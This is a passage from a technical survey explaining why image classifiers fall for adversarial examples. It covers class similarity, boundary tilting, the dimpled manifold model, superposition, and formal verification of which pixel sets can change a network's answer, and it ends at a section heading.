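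They also moved the boundary between cats and dogs without removing either class. Their training method penalised the network if a perturbation changed its output, and they could set the penalty's strength separately for each class. When they cut the penalty's strength from 6 to 0.5 for dogs, accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. Cats became harder to attack and dogs became easier, much as in the linear example with E and F.

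Adding rival classes has the opposite effect. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained MNIST classifiers on the digits 0 and 1, then 0 to 2, and so on up to all ten. Accuracy under a weak, single-step attack fell as they added digits. It also fell when they kept the training set at 10,000 images, though this left fewer examples of each digit as the number of classes grew. They always added the digits in the same order, ending with 9, a close neighbour of 4 and 7, so the results don't show whether accuracy fell because of the number of rivals or because of which digits they were.

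### What makes two classes close to a network

Background colour, like shape, can bring two classes close together for a network. Tian and colleagues gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour, and trained a network adversarially on them. Under attack, the network confused digits that shared a background colour, regardless of their shapes.

The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier can withstand every attack of that size. The experiment therefore shows which mistakes the network tends to make, but not whether smaller attacks would cause them.

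Backgrounds also mattered in photographs. Replacing the backgrounds of 1,000 CIFAR-10 cats with white raised the network's accuracy under attack from 26.2% to 40.3%, and the number of cats it classified as dogs fell from 254 to 136. Without an attack, accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The background can therefore affect how close a rival class is even when it has little effect on accuracy without an attack.

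The network's weights also contain information about which classes are related. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, removed the non-linear parts of trained networks, which left one list of pixel weights for each class. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the lists for any two animals or any two vehicles had a cosine similarity near 1, while the lists for an animal and a vehicle had a similarity near −1. The groups were less clear in ordinary networks. A network without its non-linear parts is only a rough guide to the original, but they also found similar groups in an adversarially trained linear classifier, which had no non-linear parts to remove.

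This grouping alone would make a cat harder to turn into a dog than into a truck. The gradient of the score gap between two classes is the difference between their lists of weights, so similar lists give a small gradient. If all the lists have length 1, a cosine of 0.9 between cat and dog gives a gradient of length 0.45, while a cosine of −0.9 between cat and truck gives 1.95. With equal score gaps, turning the cat into a dog would take more than four times as large a change as turning it into a truck. Dog can be the easier target only if the score gap between cat and dog is much smaller than the gap between cat and truck. Tian and colleagues found that their networks spread confidence more evenly across the classes for animals than for vehicles, which is consistent with smaller gaps.

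### Distance alone does not predict robustness

Some evidence suggests that classes are harder to confuse when their images are farther apart. Li and colleagues compared three datasets with eleven classes each: the same photographs in different editing styles, ordinary objects, and random noise in different brightness ranges. The noise classes were the farthest apart relative to the differences within each class, and the editing styles were the closest together. Networks were most robust on the noise and least robust on the styles. When the researchers made the brightness ranges overlap, robustness fell.

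Ding and colleagues found counterexamples by changing the appearance of MNIST digits. They measured the L2 distance from each image to its nearest neighbours in other classes, then averaged the smallest of these distances. In one version of the dataset, they smoothed the digits, which gave them soft grey edges. They then lowered the contrast of the original digits, and of digits with only black and white pixels, until the classes were as far apart as in the smoothed version. Adversarially trained networks had these accuracies under attack:

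| Distance between classes | Smoothed digits | Original digits, lower contrast | Black-and-white digits, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Within each row, the distance between classes is the same, but the smoothed digits have at least five times as many errors as the black-and-white ones.

Part of the explanation may be that Ding and colleagues measured distance with L2 but limited the attack with L-infinity. Two images are 7 apart under L2 if they differ by 1 at 49 pixels, or by 0.5 at 196 pixels. To reach the midpoint between them, an L-infinity attack must change pixels by 0.5 in the first case but only by 0.25 in the second. Smoothing spreads the differences between digits over more pixels, which makes an L-infinity attack easier.

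A network could also protect the black-and-white digits by, in effect, rounding each pixel to black or white. Even at the lowest contrast in the table, blank pixels have a value of about 0.1 and inked pixels about 0.9. The attack can change a pixel by at most 0.3, so it can't push either kind past 0.5, and rounding would undo it completely. Rounding is less useful for smoothed digits, because many of their pixels are already grey.

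Ding and colleagues still found, across all their versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a strong positive correlation between accuracy under attack and the distance between classes.

### Class separation

The distance between classes can show whether a robust classifier is possible, even if it doesn't predict which classes a network will confuse. A dataset is *r*-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues proved that some classifier makes no mistakes on such data and withstands every perturbation smaller than *r*.

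The idea is to give each image the class of its nearest example. Suppose an attacker moves a 4 from the dataset by less than *r*. Every example of another digit is at least 2*r* from the original 4, so it is more than *r* from the altered image. The nearest example is therefore still a 4. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) shows that a simple two-layer network can do the same calculation if its size grows in proportion to the number of examples.

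Yang and colleagues measured L-infinity distances between classes in four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. In all four, the classes were farther apart than the usual attacks could move an image. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) gives *r*, a measure of this separation, as about three to seven times the perturbation size that researchers normally use. In principle, a classifier could therefore withstand those perturbations on every image in these datasets.

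Ding and colleagues point out that the L-infinity distance between two images is nearly always close to 1, because it depends only on the pixel where they differ most. Under this measure, a 4 is about as far from a 9 as from a 0, so we can't use it to tell which digits are closest to each other.

Separation also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will label new images correctly. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes cases in which an image is closer to an example of another class than to any of its own. A new 4 might be 0.9 from the nearest 4 in the training set but only 0.8 from the nearest 9. The nearest-example classifier would mislabel it with no attack, even if all the 4s and 9s were well separated.

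The measurements also cover only images in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits so that people read them as a new class, and such images can lie between two classes that look well separated in MNIST.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of networks' remaining weakness to training methods, some of which let the class scores change too quickly near the training images. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), a machine learning conference, objected that the team had tested robustness with only one attack, which may have made some networks look stronger than they were. The objection doesn't affect the distances between images. If those distances are right, a network can have a decision boundary very close to a 4 even when the nearest real example of any other digit is far away.

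## How the tilt and curvature of the boundary create weak spots without visible meaning

Ordinary networks are often easy to attack at pixels where a person sees nothing of interest. Training rewards a network for putting real images on the correct side of the decision boundary, but real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The boundary can separate real images well and still pass very close to them in directions along which they hardly vary.

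### The data manifold

Setting all 784 pixels of an image at random almost always gives static rather than a digit. Real digits vary in a limited number of ways, such as slant, thickness and loop size. Real images therefore lie near a thin set within all possible images, called the data manifold. Slightly lengthening the bar of a 7 moves the image along the manifold, because the result is another plausible 7, while brightening a single pixel in the corner moves it off the manifold.

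Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of digit images, so researchers approximate it with an autoencoder. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, used one that compresses each digit to 16 numbers. By that estimate, 768 of the 784 independent directions lead off the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that these extra directions give attackers so much room because a network can classify the manifold well and still be wrong about points right beside it.

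### A boundary that tilts

Suppose a flat sheet of card stands upright between two groups of coins on a table. If you tilt the card until it is almost horizontal, without moving the line where it meets the table, every coin stays on the same side of the card as before. The card now passes just above one group, and its extension below the table passes just under the other. A small vertical push would take any coin through it, even though all the coins are at the same height.

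Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for linear classifiers. Suppose the images follow a normal distribution with variance 1 across the boundary and a much smaller variance *v* in the direction of the tilt. If the tilt increases from *θ*₁ to *θ*₂, the share of images whose answer changes is

(1/π) × [arctan(√*v* tan *θ*₂) − arctan(√*v* tan *θ*₁)]

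When *v* is one millionth, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the answer for only 0.2% of images. But the distance from a typical image to the boundary shrinks roughly with the cosine of the tilt, so an attack needs a perturbation only about a sixth as large.

Tanay and Griffin measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-average classifier, whose weights are the difference between the two classes' average images. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s and varied the penalty on large weights. With a strong penalty, the angle was about 4° and the weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. With a weak penalty, the angle was about 83° and the weights looked like noise. Errors on new digits were lowest at intermediate penalties. At the weakest penalties, the classifiers overfit, making almost no errors on the training digits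 but more on new ones.

They suggest that the adversarial examples of deep networks have the same origin, but they tested only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. This would fit the bounding maps for 1 and 7, which were noisy for the ordinary network and much cleaner for the adversarially trained one.

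### Why a nearly blank pixel can get a large weight

Even the most accurate classifier possible can be more sensitive to a nearly blank pixel than to a stroke, so this kind of weakness doesn't require overfitting.

Suppose that each pixel varies independently and follows a normal distribution, with a different average in each of two classes, A and B, but the same variance *σ*² in both. The logarithm of how much more likely a pixel value *x* is in class A than in class B is then

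*x* (*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / *σ*² + a constant

If the classes are equally common, adding this up over all pixels gives the classifier with the fewest errors. It is linear, and each pixel's weight is the difference in class averages divided by the variance. Take two invented pixels:

| Pixel | Difference in average ink | Standard deviation | Weight | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a distinguishing stroke | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
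| Nearly always blank | 0.02 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.16 |

The last column gives the pixel's average contribution to telling the classes apart. The stroke pixel contributes 14 times as much as the blank one, yet the same change in ink moves the score gap more than twice as far when made to the blank pixel. A change of a tenth of full ink is only a quarter of a standard deviation on the stroke pixel, which is ordinary variation, but it is two standard deviations on the blank pixel, so the classifier gives it a lot of weight.

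A block of 49 such blank pixels has a gradient of length 56, against about 26 for 49 stroke pixels. By the formula for the smallest successful change within a region, attacking the blank block therefore takes less than half as large a change under L2. The nearest-average classifier would give the stroke pixel a weight of 0.6 and the blank pixel a weight of 0.02, so attacking the blank block would take a change 30 times as large as attacking the stroke block.

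Real digits only loosely fit these assumptions. Neighbouring pixels vary together, and a blank pixel can only gain ink, so it may be a weak spot for 4s but not for 9s.

Tanay and Griffin produced much the same effect on real digits. They divided each pixel by its standard deviation, a common preparation step, and then trained a linear classifier on 3s and 7s. It misclassified only 1.2% of new digits, slightly fewer than without the rescaling. But a few pixels near the edge of the image had by far the largest weights, and changing pixels that did not touch the digit was enough to change the classifier's answer.

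A related method, which rescales combinations of pixels instead of single pixels, gave a more extreme result. Some combinations varied only because of rounding errors, and rescaling magnified these until they dominated the weights. The classifier got 98.5% of new digits right, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer.

### Pixels that never vary

If a pixel is blank in every training image, both the difference in averages and the variance are zero, and the formula gives no answer. Any weight would produce the same results on the training data, so the final weight depends on the training method.

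Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers never tilted in directions where the data had no variance, because there was nothing to overfit in those directions. But a fully connected network can keep its random starting weights for pixels that are zero in every training image, because each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its pixel's value.

The effects of these leftover weights can add up. Suppose that 100 corner pixels have never varied and each still affects the score gap with a weight of about 0.3. Together they have a gradient of length 3, the same as the top opening of the 4 in the earlier example, so an attacker could turn the 4 into a 9 by changing only the corner, with a change of about the same L2 size. Shrinking those weights to zero would make the corner harmless without changing any answers on images with blank corners. Doing the same for nearly blank pixels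 would lose some information, since each carries a little. In the invented example, a hundred of them contribute as much as seven stroke pixels.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel extend the idea to networks with curved boundaries. In their model, the boundary first moves very close to the whole data manifold during training, which they call clinging. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. If the two classes were cats and guacamole, the finished boundary would run just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. "Above" and "below" here refer to directions off the manifold, where no real images lie.

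They compare the boundary to a sheet of metal that training reshapes with small hammer blows. Only images on the wrong side of the sheet produce blows, which push it down towards the manifold where it passes above a mixed group of images, and up where it passes below. If the score gap changes steeply away from the manifold, a shallow dimple is enough for the network to classify an image with confidence. The same steepness helps an attacker, because a small step off the manifold changes the score gap a lot.

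Shamir and colleagues observed this in simulations with two and three dimensions. The boundary approached a line or a flat sheet of training points within a few rounds of training, then bent around the individual points. They could not draw the boundary of a large network, so they tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50. This distance fell over the first few rounds and then fluctuated without falling further. But it was already small before training, as they acknowledge, so they could observe much less movement of the boundary toward the images than in the simulations.

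### Turning an 8 into a 2

If the model is right, the small part of a perturbation that lies along the manifold should look like a change to the digit, and the rest should look meaningless. To test this, Shamir and colleagues slightly changed each of the autoencoder's 16 numbers in turn and recorded how the reconstructed digit changed, which gave them 16 directions along the manifold. They then took a perturbation that made a classifier classify an 8 as a 2 and split it into a combination of these directions and a remainder.

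The part along the manifold darkened segments of the 8's two loops, which would open them and leave a 2. The remainder was larger and hard to interpret. Other digits gave similar results. The part along the manifold erased the bottom of the ring in the change from a 9 to a 7, and closed the circle in the change from a 6 to a 0. On average, these readable parts accounted for only 8% of the change in the classifier's score gap for digits, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet.

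The changes look like strokes partly because an autoencoder trained on digits mostly produces changes to strokes. But the autoencoder doesn't guarantee the right strokes for a 2, so the test does show that the gradient contains some sensible information about shape. However, there are only a few examples for each dataset.

A more serious objection, based on the team's own measurements, is that almost any perturbation lies mostly off a manifold with so few dimensions. A fair test would compare attacks with random perturbations, whose total length should be about √(784/16), or 7, times the length of their part along the manifold. A higher ratio for attacks would mean that they avoid the manifold more than chance would predict.

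| Images | Ratio for a random perturbation | Ratio for an attack | Cost of an attack confined to the manifold, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

Only the CIFAR-10 attacks were more perpendicular to the manifold than a random perturbation, and the MNIST attacks were much less perpendicular than one. Shamir and colleagues reply that MNIST resembles a simple artificial case in which the attack lay entirely along the manifold, because a linear classifier can handle MNIST well. This doesn't explain the ImageNet result. They also point out that any ratio above √2 means an angle of more than 45° to the manifold, but the ratio for a random perturbation is also well above √2.

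The last column shows that successful perturbations can be several times smaller when they leave the manifold, but this is not strong evidence for the model, because the flat-boundary formula predicts almost the same numbers without any dimples. Attacks leave the manifold largely because most directions lead off it. If a perturbation follows the gradient, confining it to a set of directions should multiply the size it needs by the ratio in the third column, and the measured increases are close to that. For MNIST, confining the perturbation to the manifold increases this size less than confining it to 16 random directions, which would multiply it by 7.

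The model also doesn't predict which pixels will be weak. Ink in a blank corner and a grey smear across the stem both move the image off the manifold, and the account of how the boundary clings and dimples gives no reason for the classifier's output to change faster with one than with the other. Directions off the manifold can also be meaningful to a reader. When Shamir and colleagues confined an attack to these directions, it turned a 1 into an 8 by adding dark holes at the top and bottom of a thick stroke.

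Some of the apparent noise comes from how the perturbation's size is measured. In the photographs that Shamir and colleagues show, L2 perturbations mostly follow the object, especially its edges, while L-infinity perturbations cover the background as strongly as the object, because each step changes every pixel by the same amount.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Adversarial examples seem to belong to one large region that also contains the real images of the target class, which is what a tilted or dimpled boundary would produce. An older idea was that they sit in small isolated pockets scattered throughout the image space. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) found evidence against this in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. They took 1,000 pairs, each with a photograph and an altered image of something else that the network put in the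 same class. In every pair, they found a path between the two images along which the network's answer seemed never to change. On average, the path was only about 0.01% longer than a straight line.

They also measured how the boundary bends near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two convolutional networks. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so curvature here means how far it bends over a small distance. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few, many of which were the same from image to image. Directions they calculated from 100 training images were also unusually curved for images they had not used.

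These shared directions were also the ones in which the networks were weak. The 200 most curved made up 6.5% of all directions, and they contained this share of the length of different kinds of change:

| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.10 | 0.09 |

If the boundary were flat, an attack restricted to these 200 directions would need a perturbation about 1.6 times as large as an unrestricted attack, compared with about 4 times as large for 200 random directions. The last row fits the tilting explanation, since photographs differ less in the weak directions than expected by chance.

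The most curved directions looked like small patches of faint stripes, each confined to one part of the image, and a reader would see no meaning in them. So some places may be weak in nearly every image, whatever it shows, much as the bounding maps were similar from digit to digit.

Curvature may only accompany the weakness instead of causing it. Where the score gap changes steeply, it may also bend sharply, and steepness alone is enough to let a small change to the image succeed as an attack. The curvature condition in the random-subspace theorem concerns how well the formula for a flat boundary works, not where the gradient is large.

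He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, looked farther from the image and recorded which class lay across the boundary. For each digit image, they searched forwards and backwards along 784 random directions at right angles to one another, for a total of 1,568 searches. For CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 directions. They found several classes around ordinary digits, but around adversarial examples that had only just crossed the boundary, most directions led to a single class, typically the original one.

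That result suggests a curved boundary around the adversarial examples. He and colleagues classified 100 random points near each adversarial example, and the most common answer was correct for 95% of digits and 71% of CIFAR-10 images. If the boundary were flat, an image just past it would return to its original class in only about half of all directions. The wrong answer therefore seems to occupy only a narrow sliver of the space around an adversarial example.

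Their measurements also do not fully fit the dimpled manifold model, in which adversarial training deepens the dimples. Random directions are almost entirely off the manifold, so deeper dimples should move the boundary farther away in most of them. That happened on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the boundary moved closer in random directions, even though the smallest successful attack they found became about 20% larger.

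### Weak directions that the network uses

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that a network is weakest in exactly the directions it uses to classify images. They reject the idea that these weak directions are a by-product of careless training. In one of their examples, a faint diamond-striped pattern made a CIFAR-10 network classify almost any photograph as a frog. On their account, the pattern is part of how the network recognises real frogs, even though no person would connect the two.

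To test this, Jetley and colleagues kept only the image components in a chosen set of directions, then measured the network's accuracy. In many cases, a fairly small number of the most curved directions recovered most of the accuracy, while the same number of the flattest directions was nearly useless. Attacks also had most of their length in the directions useful for classification. When the researchers confined an attack to directions in which people could not recognise the object, it needed a much larger perturbation.

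Overfitting does not easily explain these weak directions. If the network had overfitted in them, they would help it classify training images but not new ones. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the most curved directions, accuracy was nearly the same on training and new images. The two accuracies differed only after they added less sensitive directions.

They also shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Perturbations designed for the full-size images then changed the answer only 42% of the time, though making them ten times larger raised their success rate to 88%. Accuracy on unperturbed photographs fell from 58% to 48%, which suggests that the fine detail had been useful for classification.

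The two views are closer than they sound. In the example with normal distributions, the nearly blank pixel varies little, gets the larger weight and is still useful on new images. Photographs can likewise differ only slightly in the weak directions and still differ by more than an attack has to change them. For instance, two CIFAR-10 photographs might be 15 apart under L2, and if a tenth of that were in the weak directions, they would differ there by 1.5. The average unrestricted attack in the experiments of Shamir and colleagues was 0.3.

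The same problem of scale affects the split between directions on and off the manifold. On average, the autoencoder's version of a digit was 2.1 away from the original, about twice the size of an unrestricted attack. Real digits therefore vary considerably in directions that the 16 numbers leave out, and a network could use that variation to classify them. The part of the 8-to-2 perturbation that can't be interpreted may contain features that the network depends on.

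A direct test would be to remove the weak part from new, unaltered images and measure accuracy. If the weakness comes from leftover weights or a dimple in a direction where real images never vary, accuracy should stay the same. If it comes from overfitting, accuracy should stay the same or improve. If Jetley and colleagues are right, accuracy should fall. For digits, one could test each region separately, for example by blanking an easily attacked block in the margin of every test image. Jetley and colleagues' results favour a fall in accuracy, but they removed directions that spread over the whole image, so a particular corner could still be weak for one of the other reasons.

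### Features that share directions

Recent work on the inside of networks may explain why useful features create meaningless weak spots. A network often has to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so it cannot give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. This packing, called superposition, causes interference, which means that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

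In an invented two-dimensional example, a network represents evidence for a 4 by the direction (1, 0), for a 9 by (0.6, 0.8) and for a 1 by (0, 1). It scores each digit by how far the total evidence points in that digit's direction. An image with one unit of evidence for a 4 scores 1 for 4, 0.6 for 9 and 0 for 1. Adding half a unit of evidence for a 1 raises the score for 9 to 1, level with 4, while the score for 1 rises only to 0.5. The attacker has reached the boundary with 9 without adding any evidence for a 9, and the image still contains twice as much evidence for a 4 as for any other digit. Reaching the same boundary by adding evidence for a 9 would take a full unit.

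Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using small linear networks whose features they controlled. They calculated the best attack from the feature directions and compared it with the one that projected gradient descent found. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks was 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that features didn't have to share dimensions, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example.

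They then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. For CIFAR-10, they measured how well interference between the class directions predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the source and target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten, so this interference explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions. Strong weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, raised the correlation back to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because the network then effectively used only about six dimensions. So although weight decay clears leftover weights from a blank corner, it might create weak spots elsewhere.

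In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they used a second network to break each layer's activity into separate features. A strong attack raised the number of active features in the last layer from about 126 to 351. We would expect this increase if the attack worked through interference, but an attack that worked for another reason might also activate many features.

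Stevinson and colleagues show only that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, and say that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with spare capacity. Their account helps explain why the same perturbation often fools separately trained networks, a question Shamir and colleagues left open. When features tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the small networks all arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another. When features occurred independently, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks worked on another network.

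Superposition is also compatible with both views of the weak directions. The network needs these features, as Jetley and colleagues argue, but the attack combines them in ways that real images don't, which takes the attacked image off the manifold. To predict which part of a 4 this makes weak, we would also have to know which pixels activate each interfering feature. In the small networks every input belonged to a known class, but a pixel in a digit can contribute to many features.

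## Proving which sets of pixels can and cannot change the answer

A failed attack doesn't prove that a region is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a limit on how much each pixel may change, and can either prove that no permitted change alters the answer or find one that does. If only the pixels in one region may change, the result shows whether changes to that region alone can produce an adversarial example.

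### Sufficient sets and attack sets

For a given network and image, a set of pixels is an attack set if changing only those pixels, each by at most a fixed limit *ε*, can change the network's answer. An attack set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also an attack set. Equivalently, a set is an attack set when its regional cost, measured in L-infinity, is at most *ε*.

A set of pixels is sufficient if holding it fixed guarantees the answer, whatever an attacker does to the other pixels within the limit. It is minimal if letting the attacker also change any one of its pixels breaks the guarantee. A region is safe exactly when the pixels outside it form a sufficient set, since both mean that no permitted change inside the region alters the answer.

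These ideas come from logic. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes minimal sufficient sets as answers to "Why?" and minimal attack sets as answers to "Why not?". The original definitions let the free pixels take any value. Other researchers then limited the size of the change, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) used such a limit to connect both kinds of set to adversarial examples.

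They also proved that each kind of set determines the other. A sufficient set must contain at least one pixel from every minimal attack set, because otherwise the attacker could change all the pixels in one of them. Any set that contains a pixel from every minimal attack set is also sufficient, because it leaves the attacker no complete attack set to change. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore those that contain a pixel from every minimal attack set and have no unnecessary pixels. Likewise, the minimal attack sets are those that contain a pixel from every minimal sufficient set and have no unnecessary pixels.

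Suppose an image has four groups of pixels, A, B, C and D, and the minimal attack sets are {A} and {B, C}. To block both, we have to hold A and either B or C fixed, so the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. D never matters, and B matters only together with C.

### Why a map with one number per pixel can mislead

Vulnerability is a property of sets of pixels, so a map with one number per pixel can't represent it. For example, take a linear classifier with a score gap of 2 and absolute weights that add up to 12 in pixel group A, 6 in B, 5 in C and 1 in D. The smallest L-infinity change that closes the gap is 0.17 for A alone, 0.33 for B, 0.40 for C and 2 for D. With a limit of 0.2, a map of these values would show B and C as safe. But an attacker who can change both groups needs a change of only 2/11, or about 0.18, and will succeed.

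The minimal sets also depend on the limit:

| Limit per pixel | Minimal attack sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | {A}, {B, C, D} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} |
| 0.2 | {A}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C} |
| 0.5 | {A}, {B}, {C} | {A, B, C} |

D matters when the limit is 0.17 but not when it is 0.2, because B and C can change the answer without it at the higher limit. As Huang and Marques-Silva point out, an attack set is still an attack set when the limit rises, but it may no longer be minimal.

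In a linear classifier, we can work out the effect of filling several blank pixels by adding up their weights. In a neural network, adding up the effects of individual pixels can give the wrong answer. Suppose a ReLU receives *b* + *c* − 1, where *b* and *c* are the amounts of ink in two blank pixels. Filling either pixel alone leaves the ReLU's output at zero, but filling both raises it to 1. The gradient for each blank pixel is also zero, so neither gradients nor testing the pixels one at a time would reveal their combined effect.

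The bounding maps for 1 and 7 avoid this mistake because their limits hold when all pixels change together. However, the maps don't show which pixels an attacker has to combine.

### One pixel at a time

VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds a minimal sufficient set by going through the pixels in order. It starts with every pixel fixed. At each step, it frees the next pixel, and a verifier checks whether altering that pixel and those already freed can change the answer. If the answer can change, the pixel is fixed again permanently, and the verifier gives an altered image with a different answer as a counterexample. Otherwise, the pixel stays free.

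In an illustration with nine pixels, the first three can be released without allowing a different answer. Releasing the fourth or the fifth would allow one, so both stay fixed. The sixth and seventh can be released, the eighth can't, and the ninth can. The sufficient set is therefore pixels 4, 5 and 8.

One pass is enough because the set of free pixels only grows. If freeing pixel 4 allowed an attack when three others were free, it would still allow one at the end, when six are free.

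However, the result depends on the order in which the groups are checked. In the example with four groups and a limit of 0.2, going from A to D fixes A, frees B, fixes C and frees D, which gives {A, C}. Going from D to A gives {A, B}. Both sets are correct, so B's absence from the first set doesn't mean that B is harmless.

Minimal sets can also differ in size. To find small ones, Wu and colleagues first measure how much the network's confidence falls when they change each pixel alone, then start with those that have the least effect. With a limit of 5% on MNIST, this left 181 of the 784 pixels fixed on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

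Their order doesn't always work well. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested it on a small traffic-sign network, where it left 737 of 1,024 pixels fixed on average. They also ranked the pixels by the lowest score gap that a quick proof could guarantee when only that pixel changed. Starting with the highest guarantees left 352 fixed. The searches took less than 40 seconds per image on average, so timeouts are unlikely to explain the difference.

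### Background pixels that rule out other digits

On a fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that the fixed pixels included many scattered across the background. They explain that the network relies on the absence of ink there to rule out other digits. For an image of a 1, they coloured each fixed pixel by the digit in its counterexample, and different pixels ruled out 8, 5 and 2. This fits the earlier finding that the easiest rival class to reach differs between regions.

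If the verifier answered every query, each of these background pixels belongs to at least one minimal attack set. The free pixels in that set can change the answer, but not if this pixel is removed from the set. So the pixel order alone doesn't explain why it is there.

But that attack set may be very large. With a limit of 5% and about 600 free pixels, a counterexample can add a little ink almost everywhere, and the background pixel may supply only the last small part of the change needed. The result therefore doesn't show that a blot at that spot would turn the 1 into an 8. The verifier also returns only one counterexample per pixel, and another might lead to a different digit.

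The sets also don't show why the network is sensitive to those pixels. It might have learned that an 8 has ink there, or it might only have weights left over from the start of training. The network was weak by MNIST standards, with 92.3% accuracy, although Wu and colleagues saw similar scattering in several more complicated MNIST networks.

For traffic signs, by contrast, the fixed pixels in a convolutional network were mostly on the sign itself, such as the arrow of a "keep right" sign or the number on a speed limit sign. For signs with irregular dark shapes, such as "road work", they were in the white area around the shape. The network's answer did not depend on the scenery outside the sign.

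Wu and colleagues found less scattering in convolutional MNIST networks than in fully connected ones. This gives some support to the idea that convolutional networks ignore the background, but the comparison between digits and signs can't establish it because several things change at once. The limit for signs was usually 0.5%, a tenth of the limit for digits, and the rules for ordering the pixels were different. Scenery also varies from photograph to photograph, while the blank part of a digit image is informative because ink there would usually mean a different digit.

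### What the limit on each pixel does

The size of the permitted change strongly affects which pixels seem to matter. For one image of a 0, Wu and colleagues lowered the limit in steps from 100% to 5% and coloured each pixel by the limit at which it became free. The colours showed the shape of the 0. At 1%, all pixels were free because no change within that limit could alter the answer. An empty sufficient set therefore means that the whole image is safe at that limit, though larger changes could still alter the answer.

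The limit also matters when we compare proofs with faster methods that have no guarantee. One such method, Anchors, picks out segments of an image that seem to be enough to determine the answer. Wu and colleagues kept those segments and replaced the rest with parts of other images, 1,000 times per image. The answer stayed the same through every replacement for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs, so the segments were often not enough. But VeriX's guarantee covers only changes of up to 5% or 0.5% per pixel, so the pixels it keeps fixed might also have failed this test.

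### Many minimal sets for one image

An image can have a huge number of minimal sufficient sets. If the minimal attack sets are ten separate pairs of pixels, each minimal sufficient set fixes one pixel from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal sufficient sets. Each has ten pixels, and two of them may have no pixels in common. The ten pairs describe the same weakness much more briefly, so small attack sets are often more useful for studying weak regions.

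In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) use small attack sets to estimate how close a sufficient set is to the smallest possible one. Every sufficient set must include each pixel that can change the answer alone and at least one pixel from each two-pixel attack set. If an image has five single-pixel attack sets and three two-pixel ones, and none of them overlap, every sufficient set has at least eight pixels.

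The test used an MNIST network with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons and allowed free pixels to take any value. After an hour per image, the search had found sets that were on average at most 1.61 times as large as the smallest possible. It found many single-pixel attack sets early on, but the test used the 100 digits on which the network was least confident, which are probably close to a decision boundary.

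They also tried grouping neighbouring pixels into patches and fixing or releasing each patch as a whole. None of these searches timed out, and the researchers found the results easier to read. The sufficient sets contained more pixels, though, because a single important pixel keeps its whole patch fixed.

### When the verifier runs out of time

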